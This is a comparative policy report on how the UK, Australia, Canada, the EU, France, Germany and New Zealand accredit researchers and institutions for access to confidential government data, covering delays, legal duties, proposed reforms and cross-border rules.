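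Half of the applications to the Secure Research Service in the year to September 2026 were approved within 50 working days. The average was 56 working days, including 21 spent waiting for researchers to reply or revise. After approval, the median wait for the data was 17 working days, but a few very long waits raised the average to 33. A typical project therefore goes from application to data in about three months. The Census Bureau's process takes six or seven months, much of it for a background investigation, which the British criteria for researchers do not require. The British figures cover only one secure environment, and others may be faster or slower.

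If a journal's referees ask for more analysis after a project has closed, the ONS can reopen the workspace with all its files in place. Unlike the Census Bureau, it does not require a statement of new benefits.

By July 2026 the Authority had accredited more than 6,400 researchers, nearly 1,300 projects and 12 processing environments, according to its consultation on the *Digital Economy Act 2017* criteria. Many of those researchers are not currently using data. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* reports that when just over 6,000 researchers were accredited, about 1,900 people were active on roughly 800 live projects in the Secure Research Service at any one time.

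### The changes proposed in 2026

The government told a Commons committee in June 2018 that it had drawn up that year's criteria with the Information Commissioner's Office, research organisations and privacy groups, and had consulted the public for six weeks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Research Code of Practice and Draft Accreditation Criteria* (2018). In its *Response to government consultation on Digital Economy Act 2017* (2017), the Royal Statistical Society called the draft generally clear but said that a significant number of areas needed clarification.

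The Authority began reviewing the criteria in 2025, on the grounds that research, society and technology had changed since it wrote them. It consulted on a revised version from July 31 to October 23, 2026. The main changes for researchers and their projects are these:

| Subject | 2018 criteria | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Significant proportion of mathematics or statistics | Relevant training in analysis or research methods, including mixed methods |
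| Experience, if no suitable degree | Three years of quantitative research | Two years of applied research |
| Training | Any that the Authority requires | Compulsory training in data handling and disclosure control |
| Declaration | Signed | Signed, and the Authority may ask for it again |
| Location of researchers | No express rule | Physically in the UK |
| Results | Published openly when the project ends | Published within a reasonable time, with exceptions that the Authority must explain publicly |

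Under the new threshold, a criminologist who has spent two years combining interviews with court records, for example, could qualify for full accreditation without a statistics degree. The 2018 rules would require that person to have a supervisor or at least another year of quantitative work. The ONS would have to judge what counts as "applied research", a looser term than quantitative research, and the compulsory training would have to make up for any weakness in statistics.

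The 2018 criteria require processors to act under UK jurisdiction but do not specify where researchers must be. The draft *Digital Economy Act 2017* criteria would require processors to block all access from abroad, including by accredited researchers who are travelling, and to take reasonable steps to detect people who disguise their location, for instance with a virtual private network.

The Panel had already begun to insist on this. In September 2025 it accredited the Health Informatics Centre at the University of Dundee on condition that it introduce controls to monitor users' locations, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 22 September 2025* (2025). The rule has a legal advantage, since British police can more easily seize a laptop or arrest a suspect in Britain than abroad. But it would also make it harder for British academics to collaborate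 with colleagues overseas, who would have to travel to see the data.

The proposed grounds for suspension are wider for processors than for anyone else. The 2018 list is exhaustive, while the new one only gives examples of when the Authority may act if it considers suspension or withdrawal necessary and proportionate. A processor could lose its status for damaging trust in the scheme, or after any regulator takes enforcement action over its processing, whereas the 2018 list mentions only penalties from the Information Commissioner's Office. But the draft no longer allows suspension on the ground alone that a processor has "suffered a reported or suspected data breach". That ground could have discouraged processors from reporting breaches.

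The draft has a slightly shorter list of grounds on which researchers could lose accreditation. It adds failing the required training but no longer lists penalties from the Information Commissioner's Office as a separate ground. It also adds that a project could lose accreditation once none of its researchers were accredited, but a suspected breach alone would no longer be enough.

No decision appears to have followed by early December 2026. On December 1 the UK Statistics Authority still told researchers that it used the criteria Parliament approved in July 2018. In mid-November the Royal Statistical Society's *Upcoming policy consultations* still listed the consultation as open until December 31, 2027, but the official page gives the closing date as October 23, 2026. The Panel next meets on December 15. The review is behind schedule, as the Authority had hoped to publish new criteria by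 spring 2026.

The Authority's board makes the final decision on changes to the accreditation criteria, and it probably does not need Parliament's approval. The Act requires the Authority to lay any revised code of practice before Parliament, where either House can block it within 40 days. It requires only consultation and publication for the accreditation criteria, even though the Authority issued the code and the criteria as one document in 2018. The board could therefore lower the experience threshold or ban overseas access by itself, but it could not abolish project accreditation, because the Act makes accreditation of the project a condition of releasing personal information.

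### Whether every project needs its own check

Researchers complain that the process is slow and makes them give the same information more than once. An accredited economist has already passed an assessment and promised to keep the data secret, and staff at the secure environment will check every result before it is released. The economist must still explain each new project to those staff, the ethics reviewers and the data custodians before the Authority accredits it. A request to add another outside dataset goes through the same review as a new application.

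The people who run the scheme accept much of this. The Authority and ADR UK set up a group to cut duplicate requests. The group designed a single application form for all the secure environments, which were piloting it at the end of 2025. That December the Panel's chair cited researchers' concerns about the supply of data and called for a smoother process. The chair also pointed out that assessors review a secure environment's security and capability but get no regular feedback from its users.

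Nobody had consistent figures on delay across the environments either. The Panel asked for standard measures of service times in March 2025, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 31 March 2025* (2025). The draft criteria would require processors to set their own reasonable timescales and monitor whether they meet them.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a Future Ready Evidence Base in the UK* argues that the government should go further by reforming the Act's framework and making the National Data Library, a government project to open up public data, the single gateway for secure research across fields. A single gateway could remove repeated forms, but HMRC would still decide whether to share its records unless Parliament removed that discretion.

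The case for checking projects is that vetting a person reveals little about what that person will do next. An economist who qualified to study tax credits might later want pupils' school records for a client who sells private tuition. A check on the project's purpose would prevent this, but training and a secure room would not, because the client would need only harmless-looking averages. Checking the purpose matters more for school and tax records because people cannot easily avoid providing the information, and usually nobody asked them about its use in research.

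The public register also depends on project accreditation. It lets a journalist or a worried parent look up which studies use public records, which they could hardly learn from a list of 6,400 researchers' names. Project accreditation also helps data custodians. The power to share data is permissive, so an official who doubts that a study is useful or ethical can refuse, and an independent judgment gives that official a reason to agree.

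It is hard to say how much public trust the checks secure. The Panel's quarterly minutes for 2025 record complaints about delay but no attempt to measure trust. The delay that accreditation causes is almost as uncertain, because the ONS does not say how its 50 working days are split between feasibility checks, ethics review, the custodians and the Authority. It warns that a custodian's approval can take several weeks or longer. Abolishing project accreditation would not remove that wait, and custodians might well take longer without the Authority's assurance.

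It would be better to reduce the repetition. A single form and one shared set of answers would save time without weakening the public-interest test. The Authority's decision to accredit routine projects without sending them to the Panel should also help.

Researchers also need an easy way to find out whether a dataset can answer their question before they write a full application. The Secure Research Service used to offer exploratory projects for this purpose, but in December 2025 its staff proposed to withdraw them because few people applied. Panel members suggested that the service provide simple tables of overall counts instead, so that an economist could learn before applying that only 40 firms in the sample had claimed the credit.

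## Accrediting organisations in Australia

Australian universities, not their individual researchers, must apply for accreditation under the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022. Staff at an accredited university then work with federal government records on its behalf. Parliament passed the Act to open up records that secrecy laws had kept closed, but no university had received any data under the Act when an independent reviewer reported in November 2025.

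### How the Act works

The Act grew out of a 2017 inquiry by the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy. The inquiry found that public bodies rarely shared data systematically with each other or with researchers, and estimated that better use of public data could be worth up to $64 billion a year. Stephen King, a member of the Productivity Commission and a professor at Monash University, recounts this history in the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), an independent review that the Act required.

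*Submission to the Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* (Milnes, 2025) describes three obstacles to sharing data that the government wanted to remove: secrecy laws blocked some reasonable disclosures, agencies did not know which outsiders to trust, and they were unsure what safeguards to use. The Act therefore overrides secrecy laws, sets up accreditation for the organisations that receive data, and sets common principles for sharing it.

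A data custodian under the Act is a federal body that controls data. Accredited users may request and use the data. Accredited data service providers de-identify data, link datasets or run secure environments, and some projects must use one. Only federal, state and territory bodies and Australian universities can apply for accreditation as a user or provider. The original bill of December 2020 would have also let companies and other non-government bodies apply. Parliament excluded these bodies before passing the bill, and added a compulsory review and an expiry date.

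Gayle Milnes wrote the submission as National Data Commissioner, the independent official who oversees the system, supported by about 40 staff. The Commissioner and the finance minister share the job of accrediting organisations. The Commissioner also keeps public registers, handles complaints and can investigate breaches.

If the economist's university wants records about firms, it must first show that it manages data well, keeps its computer systems secure and employs people with the right skills. The Commissioner's office aims to decide applications within two months for a user and three months for a service provider, and it has met both targets since October 2023.

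The university then sends a request to the custodian. The project must be for delivering government services, informing policy and programmes, or research and development. The Act excludes national security and law enforcement purposes, so agencies could not use it for a proposed national dataset about perpetrators of family and sexual violence.

If the custodian agrees, the two sides sign a data sharing agreement that explains how the project serves the public interest and how they will follow five principles, known internationally as the Five Safes. These cover the project's purpose, who will use the data and where, how identifiable the records are, and which results may be released. The custodian may not share the data until the Commissioner has registered the agreement. Since June 2025, the Australian Government's *Data Availability and Transparency Amendment (No. 1) Code 2025* (2025)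 has required extra terms in agreements that involve state or territory data.

The Act makes sharing that meets all these conditions lawful despite any other federal, state or territory law. Without it, a custodian has to find an exception in whichever of Australia's hundreds of federal secrecy provisions protects its records. Australasian Lawyer's *Bill introduced to reduce over a third of Commonwealth secrecy provisions* (2026) reports on a bill to repeal more than 300 of these provisions or remove their criminal penalties.

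The override does not displace the Privacy Act 1988, and it is unclear whether it covers the judge-made duty of confidence. The Population Health Research Network, which supports linking health records, asked King's review to recommend express protection like that of British custodians.

### Binding staff through their employer

Under the Act, the university only has to show that its staff in general have suitable skills, and then agree with the custodian on who will work on each project. Nobody checks the economist's degree, sets a test or administers an oath. The public register names the university, whereas Britain's names the researcher.

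The Act extends the university's permission to the people who work for it. The economist may therefore use the records only as the agreement allows, may not try to re-identify anyone in de-identified data, and may not store or open personal information outside Australia. Someone who uses the data without authority risks a civil penalty or, if reckless, prosecution.

The university has its own reason to supervise the economist. The Commissioner or the minister can suspend or cancel the university's accreditation, so one careless researcher could cause every colleague to lose access. The authorities can also attach conditions to accreditation, commonly that an organisation work in an accredited provider's secure environment rather than on its own network.

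Foreign organisations cannot be accredited, as the Australian Government (2023) confirmed in a reply to a parliamentary committee. However, a foreign researcher who works for an accredited Australian university can still use shared data. A separate national security code, which took effect in December 2022, requires extra measures to manage the risks of giving foreign individuals access. The accredited organisation must comply with this code to take part.

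The Commissioner assesses a university once for accreditation, and custodians can rely on the result for every later project, which should save work. Some custodians still repeated the security assessment. Monash University told King that federal agencies refused to let it use its own accredited secure environment and directed it to another.

Tying accreditation to a legal entity also causes trouble when governments reorganise. In July 2025 the Australian Capital Territory moved its accredited data unit into a new body, Digital Canberra, which required a new application. Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency that studies the labour market, counts as part of its parent department for some legal purposes and could not appoint the official whom the Act requires to act for an organisation. The department would have to act for the agency, even when the department was asking it for data.

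### Eight agreements

By September 30, 2025, there were 40 accredited organisations: 17 federal bodies, 11 state or territory bodies and 12 universities. Accredited organisations had made 37 requests under the Act through Dataplace, the Commissioner's online portal. According to King's review, the Commissioner had registered eight data sharing agreements, all between federal bodies building a single dataset, the National Disability Data Asset. Custodians had agreed to no other request. The agencies building the disability dataset told King that they would stop using the Act for it because they found the Act too difficult to use.

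Nineteen federal agencies reported more than 11,000 data sharing agreements outside the Act in June 2024, over a thousand for every agreement under it. The comparison is rough because the figure comes from an informal, voluntary survey, some of the agreements may be older than the Act, and many are presumably routine transfers between agencies with no connection to research. Still, federal agencies were clearly sharing data by other routes.

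The Commissioner's office had a budget of $16.7 million for 2024–25 and $14.4 million for 2025–26. The 2024–25 budget alone equals about $2 million for each agreement registered since the Act began, though it also paid for other work, including accrediting organisations, writing guidance and running a catalogue of government data.

Little changed over the following months. A ministerial briefing, the Department of Finance's *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act* (2026), reported 41 accredited organisations and 39 requests under the Act by March 31, 2026. It also reported 27 instances of data sharing through Dataplace, but that portal also handles requests under other laws. The briefing does not separate them, so this figure is not evidence that the Act had begun to work.

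Milnes defended the first three years as a deliberately cautious start. The Commissioner's office had built the accreditation process, and two independent reviews in 2024 had found it sound. Milnes argued that Parliament should now let more kinds of organisation into the scheme. King agreed that accreditation was valuable, and some custodians said it had helped them share data under other laws. The health department, for example, took assurance from accreditation when sharing a directory of Medicare patients with five states. But the Act had failed in its main purpose of getting data to users.

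### The obstacles one by one

The Murdoch Children's Research Institute in Melbourne runs GenV, a study that follows children born in Victoria between 2021 and 2023, along with their parents. It investigates conditions such as asthma, obesity and mental illness. Nearly 125,000 people have consented to GenV linking their data and have explicitly allowed it to use their records from Medicare, the public health insurance system.

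Medical research institutes are neither government bodies nor universities, so the Murdoch institute cannot use the Act. It has to apply to each custodian separately, through procedures designed for small, one-off studies. Each application often takes about six months. The institute would also have to leave the data in several secure environments, so it could not combine the records. When King reported, it was still uncertain whether GenV would get the Medicare records. This account comes from the institute and the association that represents it, and the custodians might explain the delay differently.

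Consent should have removed one of the main reasons to withhold the records. But even if Parliament had made the institute eligible and the Commissioner had accredited it, GenV could still have failed to get the records, for the same reasons that the 12 universities got nothing.

Section 25 allows a custodian to refuse a request "for any reason", but the custodian must give written reasons within 28 days of refusing. The institute cannot appeal. It could complain to the Commissioner, but the complaint would probably fail, because a custodian that refuses and gives its reasons has not broken the Act. The custodian must consider the request within a reasonable period, but the Act sets no fixed deadline. By May 2025 custodians were taking 39 days on average to assess a request, although two agencies averaged 79 and 111 days.

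If several bodies control the same data, all of them must agree. Control can mean physically holding the records or having legal authority over their use, so a dataset can easily have more than one custodian. Services Australia, which administers Medicare payments, raised this problem with King's review, and the health department noted it too. A cautious official in one agency can stop a project that another agency supports.

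A custodian that wanted to help GenV would then have to work through nearly 70 requirements for data sharing agreements in the Act and its codes. Many apply only in certain circumstances, and a reader has to understand other parts of the Act to know which ones apply. The drafters seem to have had in mind one agency giving one user a defined set of data for one project. A long-running study that keeps adding new records fits this model badly. Some agencies spent a lot of time and money studying the Act, then decided that it could not authorise what they wanted or that another law would be easier to use.

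These rules might matter less if custodians had more to gain from sharing. The benefits go mostly to the researcher and the public, while the custodian does the work and takes the blame if something goes wrong. King found that agencies were more nervous than in 2017, after large data breaches and the public inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. The Act's penalties may also have made sharing seem more dangerous.

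The right to refuse cannot be the whole explanation, because British custodians also have it and still share data for many projects. British custodians can rely on each project's accreditation, but an Australian custodian knows only that an organisation can handle data safely, so the custodian must assess the project. Refusing is also less work, because it takes only one letter and sharing the data requires negotiating a long agreement.

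### Why custodians prefer their own routes

Several custodians told King's review that they shared data well without the Act. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, already had its own data-sharing law and saw limited need for another. The health department said procedures it had developed over decades were more efficient. Services Australia sometimes used certificates that permit disclosure in the public interest. The Australian Bureau of Statistics thought the Act was mainly useful in a narrow range of cases where a secrecy law had to be overridden.

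The Australian Bureau of Statistics also has its own, much older route under the Census and Statistics Act 1905, which allows it to give researchers records without names or addresses, in a form unlikely to identify anyone. Each researcher signs an undertaking to use the records only for statistical purposes and not to identify anyone in them or pass them on. The researcher's organisation also gives an undertaking, and breaking either is an offence. After training, the researcher works in the DataLab, the Bureau's secure environment, and staff check the results before releasing them.

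The economist would probably choose this route. The DataLab gives access to the Business Longitudinal Analysis Data Environment, a set of linked records about firms that dates from 2014, and the Bureau has a similar set for individuals. Agencies built both under their own laws. They have improved research access considerably since the 2017 inquiry, as King acknowledged, and the 2022 Act did not contribute to that improvement.

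The custodians are right that data is still shared even when the Act isn't used, but their argument is weaker for people outside the established arrangements. GenV already uses the custodians' own procedures, which take six months per application and may end in refusal. Each agency also has its own forms, standards and preferred secure environments. Universities Australia, which represents the country's universities, said requests could take up to two years.

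Keeping agencies' own procedures alongside the Act can be worse than having one system, because researchers may have to apply twice. Monash researchers waited three months for answers to requests under the Act, and the agency then asked them to start again under its own procedure, which added another three months. King accepted that it made sense for each agency to keep the procedure it knew, but found the result inefficient for government as a whole. Most custodians who preferred their own procedures still wanted to keep the Act, provided that Parliament reformed it heavily.

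### Reform or expiry

King's review makes 15 recommendations and treats the first three as essential. The first is to keep the Act only if Parliament amends it to provide a clear legal route for sharing federal data.

The second recommendation is to replace detailed rules with principles. For example, instead of listing many requirements for agreements, the Act could require the parties to document the sharing properly and tell the public enough about it. Guidance and templates would supply the detail. King also suggested that sharing under the Act should be lawful wherever the Privacy Act would permit it, so that custodians would not have to satisfy two overlapping sets of privacy rules. The law may not stay simple, since the original bill was also meant to be based on principles, and custodians who are afraid of making a mistake tend to ask for more precise rules.

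The third recommendation would end custodians' unlimited right to refuse. They would agree to share by default and could refuse only when that was reasonable, considering how sensitive the data were, the applicant's level of accreditation, the work involved, and whether the applicant would soon get the data by another route. A rejected applicant could ask a more senior official in the agency to reconsider, and then go to the Commissioner. King thought the government could consider letting a minister order disclosure as a last resort.

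In return, a custodian agency that followed the Act would not be liable if the recipient misused the data. Where several agencies controlled the same records, the law could require approval from only one of them.

King argued that the second and third recommendations depend on each other. Simplifying the Act alone would still allow nervous custodians to refuse to share data, while restricting refusals alone would push agencies into a procedure they already find unworkable. If the government rejects these changes, King would let the Act's system for authorising sharing expire.

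The eighth of the 15 recommendations is to open the Act to medical research institutes. If a government adopted only the three essential recommendations, GenV would still be outside the Act.

The finance minister tabled the review on March 3, 2026. In its May briefing, the Department of Finance said that a government response was "under development". The Office of the National Data Commissioner says on an undated page, *Statutory review of the DAT Act*, that the government is considering its response. The government does not appear to have published a response or introduced a bill to extend the Act.

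The Department of Finance's *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act Review* (2026) explains that section 143 ends the Act five years after it began, so it expires on April 1, 2027 unless Parliament legislates first. King expected that amendments might take longer than that and said the government might need to extend the Act while Parliament considered them. If the Act expires, researchers can still apply through the Bureau of Statistics and the other older routes, but accredited organisations will lose the legal basis for their status.

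## Deemed employees in Canada and recognised institutions elsewhere

Canada gives outside researchers access to confidential records by treating them as employees of Statistics Canada, the national statistical office. The European Union first requires the researcher's institution to be recognised, and leaves penalties for leaks to national law. France sends requests to a committee, Germany requires researchers to complete a short legal ceremony, and in New Zealand one official decides.

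### How a Canadian contract becomes a status

Section 17 of the Government of Canada's *Statistics Act* (1985) allows only sworn employees and sworn "deemed" employees to examine identifiable returns. Section 5(3) deems people to be employees if the Chief Statistician, the head of Statistics Canada, retains them under contract "to perform special services". Such a contract therefore gives researchers the legal status they need to examine these returns once they are sworn in.

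The Act does not define a special service. According to Statistics Canada's *Application process and guidelines*, a deemed employee provides a service to the agency and needs confidential information to do so. The lead researcher must give the agency a "final product" when the contract ends, which for the economist studying research tax credits and hiring would presumably be the finished paper.

This is looser than the Census Bureau's benefit test and allows more research, but it stretches the meaning of "service". An academic who chooses the question and works on a research council grant is hardly working for the Chief Statistician. A manufacturer could argue that the academic performed no service and should never have seen its returns. Parliament could remove the doubt by naming research in section 5, much as British law does in the *Digital Economy Act 2017*.

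Researchers are deemed employees only while they perform the service, but their duty of secrecy continues afterwards. Section 17 forbids disclosure by anyone "who has been sworn", whether or not they still work with the data. Statistics Canada's *Frequently asked questions* says the oath lasts forever, and asks researchers who are still deemed employees after ten years to reaffirm it.

The oath matters more in Canada than the declaration does in Britain, where the duty comes from the statute. The main Canadian secrecy offence, which carries up to six months in prison, applies to people who have taken the oath in section 6(1). If a research centre forgot to swear someone in, it would be admitting them unlawfully and might also leave them outside that offence. Staff of a company under contract take a differently worded oath under section 6(3), which the offence does not mention, so there may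 be a gap in the law unless they take both oaths.

The status also protects researchers, because under section 18 no court can make a sworn person testify about identifiable information or hand over a return. If a competitor sued one of the manufacturers and summoned the economist as a witness, the economist could refuse to say what the firm had reported. Section 18 also protects the copies that firms keep of their own returns. American law did not protect such copies when the Federal Trade Commission demanded them in the *St. Regis* case.

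### Screening, oath and contract

An applicant sends Statistics Canada a proposal of up to ten pages. Tenured associate and full professors need no peer review. Other academics must show that a funding body has already reviewed the project or find a tenured professor to assess it, and students need a letter from their supervisor. Applicants choose their own assessors, so the assessment is a light check on quality. Statistics Canada says processing usually takes six to eight weeks.

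Approved applicants then need Reliability Status, a government security clearance. They fill in a screening form, consent to a credit check, and have their fingerprints compared with criminal records, which may cost them about $50. Anyone who has lived abroad for six or more consecutive months in the past five years also needs a police certificate from each country. A Canadian professor just back from London could still qualify with a British certificate, whereas the Census Bureau's residence rule would exclude them.

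At an orientation session, a Statistics Canada analyst administers the oath and explains how to keep results confidential. Researchers must also declare conflicts of interest, such as a paid job with one of the firms in the data. The director of the Data Access Division signs the contract last, after every member of the team has signed it and received clearance, so a delay in one co-author's police certificate can hold up the whole team.

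The contract limits researchers to the data their project needs. Our economist might ask for the Annual Survey of Manufacturing and Logging Industries, which York University's *Statistics Canada Research Data Centre* listed among its new files in 2024. Section 24 of the Act lets Statistics Canada inspect income tax returns and puts them under the same secrecy rule as survey answers. The Act therefore sets no second test for tax data like the American one, though other tax laws may still restrict what the agency can offer.

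Researchers traditionally use the data in a Research Data Centre, a secure facility on a university campus with Statistics Canada employees on site. In a document for university ethics boards, Statistics Canada (2010) described centres with swipe-card doors, no internet connection, and a ban on phones and laptops near the workstations. Only the agency's analyst could release results.

### Remote access and the employer

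Many Canadian academics no longer have to travel to a centre. Before the new system opened, *About the virtual Research Data Centre (vRDC)*, from CRDCN, the university network that hosts the centres, said researchers would be able to use about 80% of datasets from an office or home. The rest were too sensitive for remote use. The system was running at York University by 2026, and Toronto Metropolitan University's *TMU Research Data Centre* says many of the university's researchers qualify.

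Remote users still have to become deemed employees. Statistics Canada applies the same condition to clients who pay it to link new records (*Approved microdata linkages*, 2026). The Census Bureau is more cautious about where people work, requiring every newcomer to start in a research data center and approving remote work project by project.

A separate system, the Virtual Data Lab, serves government departments and other organisations. Jeglic (2024) explained to federal officials in *Leveraging data for impact analysis* that an organisation must sign an agreement, obtain accreditation and appoint a liaison to use the lab. Each researcher must also take the oath, obtain clearance, pass a test and sign a research contract. Researchers may work in a closed office at the organisation or a private space at home. A project with up to three researchers cost $13,500 a year at the 2023 rates.

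*Modernizing Access to Statistics Canada's Microdata Files*, a conference abstract from the agency, calls this a "shared-risk approach", in which the organisation helps to oversee its users. Statistics Canada has an analyst in each campus centre but cannot place one in every researcher's home. An employer can at least discipline a worker who lets a relative read the screen. When the agency gave up direct supervision, it therefore kept the personal oath and added a commitment from the organisation.

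Some users need no oath because they never see individual records. Subscribers to Real Time Remote Access submit a program in the statistical language SAS, and the system returns tables that are safe to release. Statistics Canada lists the service among its self-serve products, which have fewer restrictions. The service suits someone who wants average employment by industry, but the economist would struggle to clean and link firms' records without looking at them.

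### The European Union's two steps

Regulation 223/2009, the EU's main statistics law, allows Eurostat to give researchers confidential data for scientific purposes. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 557/2013* (2013), which is still in force, sets out the detailed procedure and excludes data that identify someone directly.

Eurostat first decides whether to recognise the institution, based on its purpose, research record, independence and data security. A university would usually qualify. A research department inside a larger organisation can also qualify if it reaches its own scientific conclusions and is separate from the organisation's policy work. A finance ministry could therefore have a recognised research unit, but the officials who write its tax policy could not use the data through that unit.

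A representative of the institution signs a confidentiality undertaking that covers all its researchers who will use the data. Eurostat says the undertaking commits them to use the data only for agreed purposes and to keep the files physically secure. Eurostat publishes a list of recognised institutions and reassesses them regularly.

The economist can then submit a research proposal. It must explain why public data are not enough, name everyone who will see the records, and describe the datasets, methods and intended publications. Each researcher signs a confidentiality declaration. Eurostat also requires the institution's contact person to countersign the proposal, so a researcher cannot use the institution's recognition without its knowledge.

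Eurostat can approve the project only if each national statistical authority that supplied records agrees. If the project covers manufacturers in France, Germany and Poland, each country's authority has four weeks to give its position. If Poland's authority refused, presumably only the Polish firms would be removed, but that could ruin a comparison of the three countries. The regulation does not treat silence as consent, although it encourages Eurostat and the national authorities to agree on a simpler procedure.

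The type of file determines where the economist works. Secure-use files have no extra statistical protection, and researchers may use them only in facilities that Eurostat runs or accredits, where someone checks the results before release. Scientific-use files have been blurred or coarsened to reduce the risk of identification, and Eurostat may release them to an institution with suitable safeguards. The institution's undertaking matters most for scientific-use files, because its own staff control the computers that hold the data.

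*Regulation (EU) 2024/3018* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) amended the EU's main law on European statistics. According to Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics*, the new definition of "use for statistical purposes" includes research and scientific purposes. That should make it harder to argue that research falls outside the purposes for which statistical offices hold confidential data. Institutions must still complete the two steps in the 2013 regulation.

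### Punishment under national law

Neither step makes a leak a crime. Under the 2013 regulation, member states and the Commission should prevent and punish breaches, and the institution's undertaking must set out sanctions, but whether anyone goes to prison depends on national law. The EU mostly leaves criminal law to its members, so the Commission could hardly have written an offence into this regulation.

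Suppose the economist works in Lyon and posts the Polish manufacturers' records online. A French prosecutor would need a French offence that covers Polish statistics obtained through Eurostat. A Polish prosecutor would need a Polish offence that applies to conduct in France, and would then need France to surrender the economist. If a colleague in another member state leaked the same file, the two could face different maximum sentences, and one might have committed no crime.

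This explains much of the emphasis on institutions. Eurostat cannot imprison researchers, but it can stop dealing with their university. Other staff there would then have good reason to be angry with the person responsible.

Canada has a stricter rule for a similar problem. Section 11 of its *Statistics Act* allows Statistics Canada to exchange survey replies with a provincial statistical agency only if the law forbids that agency to disclose them and punishes staff who do. Eurostat could apply the same test to each researcher's country. Polish firms would be better protected, but a researcher could lose access because a national parliament had been slow to make disclosure an offence.

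National criminal law is even less help when the institution is outside the EU. Eurostat has a separate form of undertaking for international organisations and for institutions in countries not covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. International organisations often have immunity from national courts, so confidentiality depends more on the wording of their undertaking.

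Bournemouth University's *Eurostat microdata use policy* passes these duties on to researchers in a non-member country. It requires them to follow its rules within the framework of Regulation 223/2009 and commits the university to helping settle disputes amicably. The British offence for accredited researchers covers records released under the British gateway, so it would not obviously apply if someone at Bournemouth leaked Eurostat's files. Eurostat would have to rely mainly on the undertaking, the university's disciplinary powers and data protection law.

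### France, Germany and New Zealand

France's 1951 statistics law generally closes survey returns about private life for 75 years and those about business for 25. As the law stood in early 2025, a researcher who needed access sooner applied to the *comité du secret statistique*, the statistical secrecy committee. Its chair was a member of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, and its members included representatives of both houses of parliament. The committee advised on each request, and the national archives administration then decided, except that the budget minister decided on requests for tax records. Researchers promised not to pass the data to anyone, and doing so was a crime.

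A committee of this kind gives people outside the statistical office a say in who sees the records and makes it harder for the office to favour researchers it likes. But it meets only periodically, so an applicant who misses one meeting must wait for the next.

Under section 16 of Germany's Federal Statistics Act, as it stood in early 2025, statistical offices could give records only to universities and other bodies that do independent research. Before researchers saw any records, an official had to place them under a formal obligation of secrecy, tell them about the criminal consequences of breaking it, and have them sign a record of the conversation. The criminal code's rules on official secrecy then applied to them much as they did to public servants. Professors who were already civil servants did not need to do this, because those rules already bound them.

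The German researcher does not become an employee of the statistical office, even in theory, and does not have to provide it with a service. German law treats the researcher like a public employee only in imposing liability for breaking secrecy. This avoids the Canadian difficulty of explaining how an academic's own project serves the Chief Statistician.

In New Zealand, the Government Statistician alone can authorise access to data for research in the public interest, under the Data and Statistics Act 2022, which replaced a 1975 statute. Researchers mostly want the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a collection of linked, de-identified records from many public bodies. The Statistician can authorise the use of tax, school and welfare records together, whereas a researcher in Australia would need every custodian to agree under the 2022 Australian Act. The Statistician may still consult the agencies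 that supplied the records. The drawback is that the Statistician must also keep the public willing to answer surveys, and so may refuse a sound but controversial project.

### Researchers who work across borders

A foreign researcher in Canada must have a work or study visa, a letter of reference and a co-investigator who is a Canadian citizen or permanent resident. According to Statistics Canada's *Deeming International Researchers* (2012), the co-investigator had to obtain clearance, take the oath and check regularly that the foreign colleague was following the rules. The co-investigator did not have to analyse any data.

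Under the same rules, Statistics Canada wrote to the university's vice-president for research about each foreign researcher, and a foreign student's dean had to promise an internal review if the student broke the rules. The model letters mentioned a penalty of five years in prison but left out the words that limit it to information that could affect market prices, so a dean could easily have thought it applied to any leak.

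These requirements make it more likely that someone notices a problem, but a researcher can still take home what they remember. If a visiting French economist discloses a Canadian firm's figures after returning to Lyon, the duty still applies, but Canadian police cannot make an arrest there. The co-investigator is easier to find, but choosing a careless colleague is not a secrecy offence.

Other countries restrict where researchers can work. The United States bans work from overseas, and Britain has proposed a similar rule. German statistical offices have generally not sent files to universities abroad, and have offered foreign researchers a desk in a secure room instead. France's secure data centre, the CASD, supplies sealed terminals that users unlock with a fingerprint, and has installed some abroad. These terminals prevent copying without relying on a foreign court, which makes them more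 useful than a prison sentence that nobody can enforce. But users can still remember what they read on the screen, such as a large employer's sales.

### Binding the person, the institution or both

The main schemes divide responsibility as follows. The French, German and New Zealand rows describe the law in early 2025.

| Scheme | Who holds the status | Who signs | Who approves the project | Who may refuse | How long the duty lasts |
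|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Special Sworn Status | Individual | Individual and a Bureau official | Census Bureau, plus the IRS for tax data | Either of them, or another owner of the data | Life |
| US agents under CIPSEA | Individual | Individual or, in some cases, employer | Agency that holds the data | That agency | No end date in the Act |
| UK accreditation | Individual, with separate accreditation for project and processor | Individual | UK Statistics Authority | The Authority or the data custodian | No end date in the Act |
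| Australia's 2022 Act | Organisation | Organisation and custodian | Custodian | Any custodian of the data | While the data remain in the scheme |
| Canada | Individual, plus the organisation for the Virtual Data Lab | Individual, plus the organisation for the Virtual Data Lab | Statistics Canada | Statistics Canada | Life |
| European Union | Institution | Institution and each researcher | Eurostat, with national authorities' consent | Eurostat or the authority that supplied the data | No term in the 2013 regulation |
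| France | Individual, for a named project | Individual | Archives administration, or budget minister for tax data | The same bodies, after the committee's advice | No fixed end, but survey returns eventually open |
| Germany | Individual at an eligible institution | Individual | Statistical office | Statistical office | No fixed end |
| New Zealand | Whoever the Statistician authorises | Researcher | Government Statistician | Government Statistician | Presumably no fixed end |

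A personal duty still binds researchers after they change jobs. An economist who leaves a university for a consultancy still remembers what they learned about the manufacturers, but the university can no longer discipline them. A personal oath or declaration also makes it difficult for researchers to claim later that nobody explained the rules. Australia's 2022 Act binds staff without requiring an oath or declaration, so it relies on universities to tell them about their duty.

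Institutions control the computers and the locks, a fact reflected in the American education licences. They also expect to apply for data again, so they have more to lose from a breach than a doctoral student who needs one dataset for a thesis. But punishing a whole university also hurts colleagues who did nothing wrong, and a retired economist with no affiliation cannot use Eurostat's scheme, however trustworthy they are.

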